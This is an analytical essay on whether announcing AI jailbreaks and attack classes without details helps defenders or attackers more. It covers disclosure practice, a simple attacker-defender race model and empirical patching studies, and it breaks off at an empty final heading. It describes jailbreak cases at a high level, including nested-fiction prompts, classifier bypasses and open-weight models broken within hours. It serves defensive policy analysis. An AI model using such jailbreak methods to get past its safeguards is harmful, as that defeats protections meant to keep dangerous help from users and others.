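# Partial disclosure of AI attack classes: does it help defenders or attackers more?

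## What is partial disclosure, and how does an attack class differ from a single flaw?

Partial disclosure means announcing that a flaw or an attack exists while withholding what others would need to reproduce it. Suppose a researcher posts that a certain prompt gets every leading AI model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse, but won't share the prompt. A jailbreak announced and withheld in July 2026 is a recent example. The companies that make the models, their customers, government officials, and people who would like to misuse the models can all learn from the post that the attack exists, but they don't directly learn how to do it. The question of whether such posts help defenders more than attackers didn't start with AI. It came up in 2008, when researchers announced a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and kept the details for later.

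### Ways of disclosing a flaw

Most of the vocabulary comes from software security, and much of it from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between finders of flaws and software vendors since 1988. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists the main positions. Full disclosure means publishing the flaw and the method of attack to everyone at once, with a day's warning to the vendor or none. It usually includes a proof of concept, which is working code (or, for an AI model, a working prompt) that demonstrates the attack. Supporters think that customers deserve to know about flaws in the products they use, and that publicity forces the vendor to act. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of secrecy before publication is called the embargo. Google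 Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they meet that deadline, publishes the details 30 days after the fix.

CERT/CC calls partial disclosure "limited disclosure". The finder withholds the proof of concept or other technical details to slow attackers until the vendor releases a fix.

A disclosure can be both partial and coordinated. "Coordinated" describes who hears first and when, while "partial" describes how much the public hears. CERT/CC observes that a coordinated disclosure typically ends in a limited one. The researcher with the secret prompt may have sent it to every vendor a month before posting, or may have told nobody, and the post could read the same either way. If the vendors were told, they already have the method, and the post adds only pressure and a public warning. If nobody was told,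 the post is all that anyone has to work with.

A patch is a change to the product that removes the flaw. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Google Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, because attackers study patches to identify the flaw.

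In AI, a jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid outsiders to attack a prototype defence, it gave them ten forbidden queries and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. "Universal" therefore describes the range of requests a jailbreak works on. Working on every leading model is a separate property, and a jailbreak can have either property without the other.

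The prototype defence was a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Classifiers have made the word "jailbreak" less clear. When a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not one, because the researcher had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals but had not beaten the classifiers that guard against the worst uses. If an announcement mentions a "jailbreak" without giving details, readers can't tell which of these defences failed.

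### How much an announcement can reveal

There are several levels of disclosure between saying nothing about a flaw and publishing a working attack. Suppose a library has a self-service kiosk, the Larch, that lends each reader at most five books. The kiosk credits a return as soon as a book enters the slot, so a reader can pull the book back out and keep it while still getting the credit.

| What the announcement reveals | What the finder would publish |
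| --- | --- |
| That something exists | "Readers can get round the lending limit on a library kiosk." |
| Which products are affected | "It works on the Larch, models 2 and 3." |
| The category of flaw | "The kiosk gives credit too early." |
| The components involved | "The trouble lies between the return slot and the loan counter." |
| The method | "Put a book in the slot, wait for the beep, pull it out." |
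| A working artefact | A ribbon, cut to length, that pulls the book back every time. |

Some of these steps reveal more than others, and the first two may reveal very little. Google Project Zero argues that all sufficiently complex software contains flaws, so announcing a newly reported one in, say, Android's media server gives an attacker little useful information. In the kiosk example, the third step adds the most. Someone who hears "credit too early" and has a Larch to test would probably find the rest in an afternoon.

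The last step, from demonstration to working attack, also varies in difficulty. Project Zero says that almost all of its proofs of concept need substantial further work before anyone could use them in a real attack. The ribbon needs none, and a jailbreak prompt is often more like the ribbon, because anyone who has the prompt can use it unchanged.

Two recent proposals for rating jailbreaks try to measure how far a technique has spread. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has a "diffusion" scale that runs from a single sophisticated team, through semi-capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique and then an openly published prompt. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes "discoverability", on which a public technique gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets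 zero. A jailbreak that its finder has announced but withheld would presumably get zero too, which is right only if the announcement revealed nothing that would help others find the technique.

### One flaw and a whole class

Spring and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how specific they are. The most specific is the instance, such as the Larch in one particular branch library. The next level is the flaw in the product, which in real software gets a CVE number, an identifier from a shared public catalogue. The level above that is the category, which is listed in a separate catalogue called CWE. "Buffer overflow" is a CWE entry, and many CVE entries may be examples of it.

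A second, independent scale is the level at which the flaw occurs. It may be in a product's configuration, in its code, in a protocol that many products follow, or in an underlying algorithm. If a protocol is flawed, every product that follows it has the flaw.

An attack class is a family of attacks that share one underlying weakness, so fixing one instance leaves others open. The class behind the kiosk flaw would include attacks on any machine that gives credit before it has firm hold of the object, perhaps bottle-return machines or drop boxes for hire equipment. The maker of the Larch can delay the beep, but that doesn't protect the bottle machine, whose maker may never hear of the flaw. A class is also harder to name safely. The finder can call a single flaw "a bug in the Larch 3", which reveals almost nothing, but the natural name for the class is something like "early-credit attack",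 which gives away the method. Partial disclosure depends on the gap between the category step and the method step, which is wide for most single bugs but can disappear for a class.

Both problems appear in a real notice about AI models, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One jailbreak worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other worked on seven, each with nearly identical wording across services. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness rather than eight separate mistakes. The finder had named the first jailbreak "Inception", and it relied on placing one fictional scenario inside another, so anyone who had seen the film of that name could have made a fair guess at the method.

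Similarly, the phrase "works on every leading model" describes which products are affected, but a careful reader can also infer from it that the cause is probably something the models share rather than a quirk of one company's filter.

An embargo is harder to run when an attack works across vendors. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a reporting system for AI flaws, calls for better coordination partly because universal vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers at once. More vendors means that more people know about the flaw before it is made public, and CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. It adds that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce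 risk, since attackers may find the flaw on their own, which is called rediscovery.

In the extreme case, there is nobody to notify about an attack class. In March 2020 CERT/CC published a notice about gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, in which a computer adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. An attacker can take an input that a network trained this way classifies correctly and alter it slightly so that it gets a completely different label. Finding such an alteration took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the notice wasn't about a particular product, and it knew of no specific practical solution. Training a network on altered inputs makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee protection. CERT/CC later asked, in the web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated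 Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), whom it should have contacted. The people who devised gradient descent could write another paper, but that wouldn't fix systems already in use, and the companies that use gradient descent are hard to identify.

Sources disagree about whether an attack class always resists a single fix. Google has said that dealing with jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers users to report them through its products' feedback buttons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

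Anthropic's first classifier system cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, which no patch for a single prompt could have done, but two broad categories of attack still got through. This was partly because the system evaluated inputs and outputs separately, and Anthropic had to redesign it to evaluate them together. The redesigned classifier cut successful attempts by human testers by more than half. Defenders can therefore counter a class of attacks, but apparently more by redesigning the defence than by patching it.

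### Why fixing a model is not like patching software

Unlike most software attacks, jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, so anyone with a chat window can try a variant every minute. A vague hint that wouldn't help most people attack a router may be enough for them to start attacking a chatbot.

The vendor has no faulty line of code to correct, because a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. As CNAS explains, no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so some of the boundary between the two stays open to attack. The vendor can move that boundary by retraining the model or its classifier. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags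 more harmless requests during routine coding.

"Over 99%" is a different kind of result from a patch, which removes a flaw such as a buffer overflow entirely if done correctly. If one jailbreak attempt in a hundred got through and attempts were independent, someone who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The true odds are better for the defence than that. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, and it says that what the model may still reveal in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But it considers full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible", and says in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

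Hosted models do have one advantage because the vendor runs them on its own servers. A new classifier protects every user as soon as the vendor switches it on. This puts hosted models at the quick end of the range CERT/CC describes, in which online services can often fix a flaw for most customers quickly, installed software stays unfixed until its owners act, and some embedded devices need physical replacement.

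No fix will ever reach every copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 and described them as resistant to jailbreaks. Within hours, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator had got past their safeguards, as Gülen (2025) reported in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't recall or alter the copies people have already downloaded, or require anyone to run a classifier alongside them. The embargo therefore has no natural end for those copies.

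### Who the defenders are

Vendors need more detail than any other defender. To retrain a classifier against an attack, a vendor needs the method and preferably the prompts. If it learns only that a jailbreak exists, it can do little more than have its own testers look for it. Private reporting is supposed to supply the missing detail, but *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' policies, found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reporting flaws.

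When an attack also works on other vendors' models, those vendors need nearly as much detail and may have more trouble getting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons must sign non-disclosure agreements. Those agreements don't clearly let them warn another company about the same jailbreak.

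Users, including businesses that build on a model, can't repair it and have little use for the attack method. They need to know which products are affected, how serious the flaw is and what to do until it is fixed. This information can be enough to prompt drastic action. In October 2026, after researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, site owners around the world took their sites offline while they applied the fix (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). A milder option is to switch products, as CERT/CC controversially advised browser users to do in 2004. If an announcement covers every leading model, users lose that option and can only limit what they let the model do or stop using it.

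Governments can act with less detail about a jailbreak than anyone else. CNAS lists measures they can take, from making sure the vendor patches the jailbreak to restricting access to verified users or cutting off the public altogether. They can also strengthen whatever the jailbreak threatens, such as the computer systems that attackers would probably target. Officials don't need to know the prompt to do any of this. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it because of the jailbreak that Amazon had found. Anthropic, which had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, suspended the model for everyone. The company described what it had seen of the case against the model by then as "verbal evidence".

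## How can the gain to defenders be weighed against the gain to attackers?

An attacker who hears only that an attack exists learns that a search for it will succeed, and usually gets a narrower place to look. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes both risks from that of revealing the method itself. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because once somebody has built a nuclear bomb, others know that trying to copy it isn't a waste of time. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary faces "a vast search task", and anyone who points out the most promising ones makes that search easier.

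Withholding the prompt removes the data hazard but not the other two, and it may even make the attention hazard worse. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices somebody hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable, so calling a jailbreak too dangerous to publish advertises it more than just saying it exists.

A partial disclosure may lead more people to search for the attack method and help each of them search faster. If it doubles the number of searchers and makes each of them 1.5 times as fast, attackers as a group will find the method three times as fast. This factor, the hint multiplier h, is probably above 1 for most announcements. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research that found that disclosing software flaws made attacks more frequent in the short run, though a full disclosure gives attackers much more than a hint.

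Defenders' gain from partial disclosure depends on what they already know. If a vendor already has the method from a private report, disclosure gives it a reason to fix the problem sooner and gives its security staff an argument for a bigger budget. Its press office also gets calls from journalists and customers. A vendor without the method gets all of this, plus the same clue about the method that attackers get. Users can take precautions until the fix arrives, such as cutting off a chatbot's access to their email.

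Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call one benefit of disclosure to defenders "sounding the alarm", which is redundant if they already know about the problem. Every AI company knows that jailbreaks exist, so announcing this again helps them little. They would learn something new from a report that an attack gets past the classifier guarding against questions about weapons.

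The factor by which the announcement shortens the time to a fix is the defence speed-up, s.

### A simple model of the race

The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions rather than measurements.

Suppose that no attacker has the method today and that attackers as a group find it at a constant rate of λ per week. If λ is 0.02, they have about a 2% chance of finding it in any given week. The fix takes D weeks, with or without a private report to the vendor, as long as nobody makes a public announcement. The chance that attackers find the method before the fix arrives is then

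1 − exp(−λD),

where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. An announcement multiplies λ by h and divides D by s, so the chance becomes

1 − exp(−hλD/s).

This is lower than before only if h is less than s. For example, if an announcement makes attackers three times as fast, it must also make the fix more than three times as fast.

The other quantity of interest is the exposed time, the number of weeks in which attackers have the method and defenders don't yet have the fix. If attackers find the method in week 10 and the fix arrives in week 26, there are 16 exposed weeks. If they don't find it in time, there are none. Averaged over all the possible dates, the expected exposed time under silence is

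D − (1 − exp(−λD))/λ.

When λD is small, this is close to λD²/2, because attackers have a chance of about λD of finding the method in time, and if they do, they find it on average halfway through, which leaves them D/2 weeks to use it. After an announcement the same approximation gives hλD²/(2s²), so exposed time falls if h is less than about s². The speed-up is squared because a quicker fix gives attackers less time both to find the method and to use it. For larger values of λD the rule is cautious, since any h below s² still lowers exposed time and so do some values above it.

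The table shows an example with λ = 0.02 a week, D = 26 weeks, h = 3 and s = 2, along with three variations on it.

| Case | Chance attackers have the method before the fix, silence | Same, announcement | Expected exposed weeks, silence | Same, announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic example | 41% | 54% | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Attackers already have the method with probability one half | 70% | 77% | 15.9 | 8.5 |
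| Attackers search ten times as fast (λ = 0.2) | 99% | over 99.9% | 21.0 | 11.3 |
| The announcement can't speed up the fix (s = 1) | 41% | 79% | 5.7 | 12.8 |

In the basic example, the announcement makes attackers more likely to get the method before the fix is out, but reduces the number of weeks they can expect to use it. Whether the researcher should announce therefore depends on the kind of harm. A jailbreak that helps fraudsters write convincing emails does its damage week by week, so exposed time is the right measure and the announcement helps. A jailbreak that gives a terrorist group the missing step towards a weapon might only have to work once, so the chance that attackers get it before the fix matters more. The announcement would reduce that chance only if the vendor released the fix in under 8.7 weeks (26 divided by 3).

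But even a catastrophic attack may take time to carry out. Suppose attackers with the method have a 1% chance of causing the disaster in each exposed week. Then the overall chance of disaster is 5.2% under silence and 3.8% after the announcement, so announcing is better again. The argument for silence is strongest when a single use would be catastrophic and attackers could carry it out soon after finding the method.

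### When attackers may already know

If attackers already have the method, staying silent protects no one, and halving the time to a fix cuts exposed time by 13 weeks. In the second row of the table, attackers already have the method in half of cases, so the announcement reduces exposed time by much more than in the basic example. The announcement still raises the chance that attackers have the method, but by 7 percentage points instead of 14.

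People in computer security often assume that they are in roughly this position, while soldiers assume the opposite. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) tried to explain why both could be right. He rates a disclosure's help to attackers and its help to defenders as high or low. In the "open source" case, attackers learn little they didn't know and defenders benefit a lot, so h is near 1 and s is large. In the military case, disclosure helps attackers and does little for defenders. If it helps neither much, the information is effectively in the public domain. If it helps both, Swire calls the case "information sharing".

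Announcements of attack classes often fall in this last group, where a ranking of high or low isn't enough to decide. The basic example, with h = 3 and s = 2, would count as information sharing. So would a case with h = 2 and s = 3, which lowers both the chance and the exposed time.

Swire also explains why secrecy is worth less in computing. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well on the first trespasser, but if that trespasser survives or has friends watching, the next one walks around it. Software attackers are more like the later trespassers, since they can easily try many times and tell each other what they learn. Chatbots are an extreme case because a new attempt takes only one message.

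In the model, λ is high when attackers can easily make repeated attempts. With λ ten times higher, attackers are almost certain to find the method within 26 weeks whatever the researcher does. The announcement then adds less than one percentage point to their chances and reduces exposure by nearly ten weeks. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion using a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. Disclosure, which here means releasing an update, can be the best policy only when the hacker needs few resources to search for an unknown flaw. This condition matters more as AI takes over some of the searching.

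However, h could also be higher when attempts take little effort, because attackers can test a hint immediately. With h = 10 instead of 3, the basic example gives 8.4 exposed weeks after the announcement, which is worse than staying silent.

It is also hard to find out what attackers know. Swire compared the open-source view to the strong form of the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, public or private. By analogy, outsiders already know about every flaw, so disclosing one can't help them. In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security specialist Adam Shostack (2004) thought this put the assumption too strongly, because attackers need only know *sufficient* information already. How much they know depends on how well the underground market in such information works, which is hard to see from outside. Shostack also warned against underestimating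 how quickly attackers learn, as in "Oh, no, that'll take them weeks to figure out." Swire agreed in the comments that attackers' learning is often hard to estimate, and added that if incomplete information is enough for them, there is less reason to withhold it.

That last inference needs some care when applied to partial disclosure. If attackers can manage with incomplete information, they may already have enough, as Swire says, and silence may achieve little. But if they don't have enough yet, an incomplete announcement may be all they need, so withholding the details may achieve little too.

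### When nothing can speed up the fix

In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Shevlane and Dafoe use this as an example of a flaw with no cheap fix. The researcher said there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys, and building owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

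This is the s = 1 case in the table. If h is above 1 and the fix comes no sooner, the announcement raises the chance from 41% to 79% and expected exposure from 5.7 to 12.8 weeks. Only the precautions that users take in the meantime can justify it. In the example, those precautions would have to prevent about 55% of the harm in each exposed week to offset the longer exposure. That may be realistic if users can switch off a risky feature, but it is much less so if the potential victims aren't users, since people who receive a fraudulent email can't change the settings of the chatbot that wrote it.

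Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research is closer to the master key case than most software flaws are. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch fully resolves it, and automatic updates distribute the patch. Misused AI tends to exploit social habits instead. In one fraud they cite, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security.

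Their 2020 paper is mainly about publishing AI research that others could misuse, such as a text generator. Disclosing flaws in AI systems is a somewhat different matter. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, two of their criteria conflict. The company can roll out a fix centrally, as with a website, which favours disclosure. But the weakness may be fundamental to the system, so that no superficial change will remove it. Announcing an attack class could speed up the first few countermeasures and do almost nothing for the underlying problem.

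### Pressure without publicity

So far D has been a fixed number that an announcement can reduce, but vendors partly choose it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period before disclosure, and the vendor decides when to release its patch. In the model, the best deadline falls between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, long enough for the vendor to write the patch but short enough to make the vendor hurry.

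A private deadline is a strong alternative to partial disclosure because it puts pressure on the vendor without alerting attackers. It provides some of the speed-up while h is still 1. Suppose that the deadline alone brings the fix forward from 26 weeks to 15, which is realistic for software. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI and vulnerability research, found that vendors with a 120-day deadline took a median of 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the example, attackers would then have a 26% chance of finding the method before the fix, and expected exposure would be 2.0 weeks. Both figures are about half of those for the public announcement, even though the announcement produces a faster fix (13 weeks).

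So a researcher who can report privately and set a deadline should ask how much sooner the fix would come if they also made an announcement. If the announcement shortens the wait only from 15 weeks to 13, s is about 1.15, and even a small hint to attackers would outweigh the gain unless users can take good precautions. Public announcements help more when the vendor ignores private reports, or when the finder can't identify everyone who needs to act. Both are more likely with an attack class than with a single bug. The gradient descent flaw is an extreme case because there was no vendor to set a deadline for.

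A researcher can also announce the flaw now and set a date for publishing the details. The vendor then faces both public attention and a deadline, but attackers get a hint on the first day.

### How the steps of a fix change the result

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar race in more detail, but for a different decision, namely when an AI lab should release a model that can both find and fix flaws. In its game, the defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for users to finish installing it. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the defender's patch. Each step except shipping has some probability of success in a given week, and a better AI model raises that probability.

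One study compared five AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. When both sides always had the same model, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as the models improved, and the defender was hardly better off. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was one generation behind, the defender's losses were 28% lower than with equal access, and the attack frequency was 0.26. Giving defenders early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the random draws used to account for uncertainty. For the release of Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 168 days. That figure is very approximate, since five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. The study presents it as support for a strategy rather than as a precise duration.

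In the simple model, if h equals s, the chance of attackers winning the race stays the same and exposed time falls. Landolt and colleagues are less optimistic, finding that speeding up both sides equally doesn't help the defender. At least part of the difference arises because a better AI model doesn't make users in their game install patches any sooner.

Adding this to the basic example changes the answer. Suppose the 26 weeks consist of 17 weeks to produce the fix and nine in which users install it at a steady pace, and the announcement halves only the first part. Expected exposure, averaged over users, is then 4.1 weeks with or without the announcement. The announcement therefore helps only if it also makes users install the fix faster, which it might. The vendor of a hosted AI model can protect all users at once, so the original figures fit hosted models better than installed software.

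### What the model omits

The model assumes the announcement is true, but the finder may be mistaken or exaggerating, and outsiders can't easily check if the finder withholds the evidence. A false alarm wastes defenders' time, and after several, a vendor may stop reacting, which brings s close to 1 for true announcements too.

Even a true alarm takes staff away from other work. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company that can repair only so many flaws at once. If reports arrive faster than the company can deal with them, it gets worse at deciding which are urgent, and the backlog leaves it more exposed. An announcement could therefore halve the time to one fix but delay several others, and the h and s model would count only the faster fix.

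It also treats attackers as one group with a single rate, although some are much more skilled than others. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication is most useful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it. A working prompt extends the zone to people with almost no skill. A bare announcement helps a smaller and more capable group, since its members still have to find the method, but they may be the ones who can do the most damage, and any of them might publish the prompt afterwards.

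Finally, the model assumes that exposure ends when the fix arrives. A retrained classifier usually leaves some jailbreaks possible, so λ falls without reaching zero. A hint about an attack class can remain useful after the vendor has blocked the original prompt, because attackers can use it to choose which variants to try next. If the vendor takes 13 weeks to retrain a classifier on one family of prompts and attackers need only a few more weeks to adapt, the example overstates the gain from the 13 weeks saved. For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, the announcement can help only if people respond by replacing those copies or using them more carefully.

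## How much does publicity speed up vendors and attackers?

Most of the statistics on disclosure come from ordinary software, where databases record when a flaw became public and when the vendor patched it. Researchers have used these records to estimate quantities close to the model's defence speed-up s, hint multiplier h, and λ, the rate at which attackers find a flaw unaided. Nearly all of this work compares full disclosure with secrecy or coordinated disclosure, and a bare announcement lies somewhere in between.

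### How much sooner the fix arrives

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) concluded that public disclosure of a flaw makes a vendor 137% more likely to patch it, and that instant disclosure brings the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than mild ones. The study combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability reports.

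Neither figure is s, which depends on how long the patch would have taken otherwise. If it would have taken 26 weeks, as in the basic example, saving 29 days gives an s of only about 1.2, and an announcement would reduce exposed time only if h were below about 1.4. If it would have taken 50 days, the same saving cuts the time to 21 days, and s is about 2.4. The 50-day case fits the 137% figure better, because a vendor that is 2.37 times as likely to release its patch on any given day should take a bit less than half as long on average. This is a rough reconstruction, since the two figures may not describe quite the same comparison.

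The effect is also less obvious in the raw data. The blog Shape of Code (2016) used data from 2001 to 2003, shared by the same researchers, to plot the share of flaws still unpatched over time. The curve seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity makes vendors hurry. This may be because it combines flaws that reached vendors in different ways. Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled, perhaps because CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and supplied useful analysis. If the people who found those flaws were also more likely to publish them immediately, the raw curve would understate how much publicity speeds up patching. The same finding suggests that a good private report can speed up a patch too.

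A patch protects users only after they install it, and the evidence on installation is less favourable to publicity. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* examined flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using data from Kenna Security on 13 million devices and other assets at nearly 500 organisations. It found that when someone released exploit code, meaning a working attack, before the vendor had a patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier and organisations fixed the flaws about 10 days more slowly. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reported on research by the same two firms into 473 exploited flaws, which also found that early exploit code created no sense of urgency among companies.

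The early exploit code didn't necessarily cause the 10-day delay, because the flaws it targeted may have been harder to fix or may have belonged to slower vendors. But if a published attack made companies much quicker to protect themselves, a dataset this large should show some sign of it. This is encouraging for partial disclosure, because a working attack is the first thing a finder would withhold, and withholding it seems to delay users' protection little, if at all.

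### What publication does to attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with honeypots, which are computers that have no legitimate users, so any traffic that reaches them is suspicious. They used recordings from 14 honeypots running several operating systems, made over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 software flaws at random and matched the traffic against known attack patterns for each. They compared how often attackers tried to use a flaw when it was secret, public without a patch, and public with a patch. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks.

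Their simpler estimate, which uses the secret flaws as a control group, is 0.74 extra attacks per computer per day after publication, but it appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the table lists the change as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average is about 0.25, which chance could easily produce in a sample this noisy. Their regression, which adjusts for date, location and lasting differences between flaws, puts the increase at about 0.11 attacks a day. The honeypot data therefore suggest that publication brings more attacks, but the evidence is weaker than the 0.74 estimate implies.

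The timing result is more useful for the hint multiplier, h. When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came 40 days later on average. When a patch came out at the same time, the first attack came after 16 days on average. Arora and colleagues think attackers learned from the patches. Taken at face value, adding a patch to a public notice made attackers 2.5 times as fast. This is one of the few published numbers that resembles h, although it measures the effect of adding a patch to a notice rather than the effect of the notice itself. The two groups of flaws may also have differed in other ways, and nine short observation periods in 13 months can't date a first attack very precisely.

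Attackers also used flaws before publication. In 37 of the 153 cases in which a flaw attracted attacks during an observation period, the flaw was still secret. This gives some support to the variation on the basic example in which attackers may already have the method, at least for flaws that interest them.

Honeypots count attempted attacks but can't show how much damage they would have done on a real network. They also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used alerts from real companies' intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for signs of attack. The data included 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, according to Mitra and Ransbotham's article for LSE Business Review. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

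They compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws whose finders had first told the vendor or a security company. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and a firm that had not yet been attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. But the attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found a slight fall in the total.

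Mitra and Ransbotham infer that defenders put countermeasures in place sooner, since attackers tend to give up on a flaw when attacks on it stop working. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their result is probably the best evidence that publicity speeds up both sides, meaning h and s are both above 1 for full disclosure. If the number of attacks is roughly proportional to exposed time, then full disclosure in 2006 and 2007 was close to the break-even point, where h is about s². But the study compares full disclosure with limited disclosure, after which the public usually hears about the flaw anyway, so it doesn't show how either policy compares with silence.

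*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) reports much larger numbers. It studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it publicly. The security company Symantec had records, from 2008 onwards, of the program files downloaded on 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share this data. Bilge and Dumitras searched the records to see when files that Symantec had since linked to known flaws first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks.

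These attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they had reached fewer than 1,000 computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

That doesn't mean that h can be 100,000. Each of these flaws was already known to at least one attacker, so the increase measures how an attack spreads from a few skilled users to many others, rather than how soon the first attacker finds the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras also changed what they counted, from downloads of the malicious files before disclosure to detections by Symantec's antivirus software afterwards. Some of the increase could come from that change, though probably not a factor of thousands. The disclosures also generally came with technical details or a patch, which a bare announcement would lack.

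Staying silent about these 18 flaws would have kept them from most attackers, but not all. So even a finder who suspects that someone is already using a flaw has a reason to withhold the details.

Bilge and Dumitras also point out that an attacker who expects a flaw to become public soon has a reason to use it while it still works. In 2011, intruders who broke into the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public. The Witty worm of 2004 appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed, which led some researchers to suspect that its author had held back a working attack until the patch was imminent. Announcing a flaw without details, but with a date for publishing them, gives any attacker who already knows the flaw a reason to use it before that date.

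Severity complicates all these comparisons. Serious flaws are more likely to make the news and more worth attacking, so publicised flaws would attract more attacks even if publicity had no effect. The honeypot regression avoids part of this problem by following each flaw over time, but somebody may have published a flaw because attacks on it had already begun.

Bilge and Dumitras found that, among flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that malicious software later exploited, 42% had an exploit in circulation within 30 days of disclosure. The honeypot averages of 16 and 40 days are on a similar scale. All these figures predate attackers' access to AI agents that can read a vulnerability notice and write the exploit themselves, so anyone planning a disclosure now should expect defenders to have less time.

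### How often someone else finds the flaw

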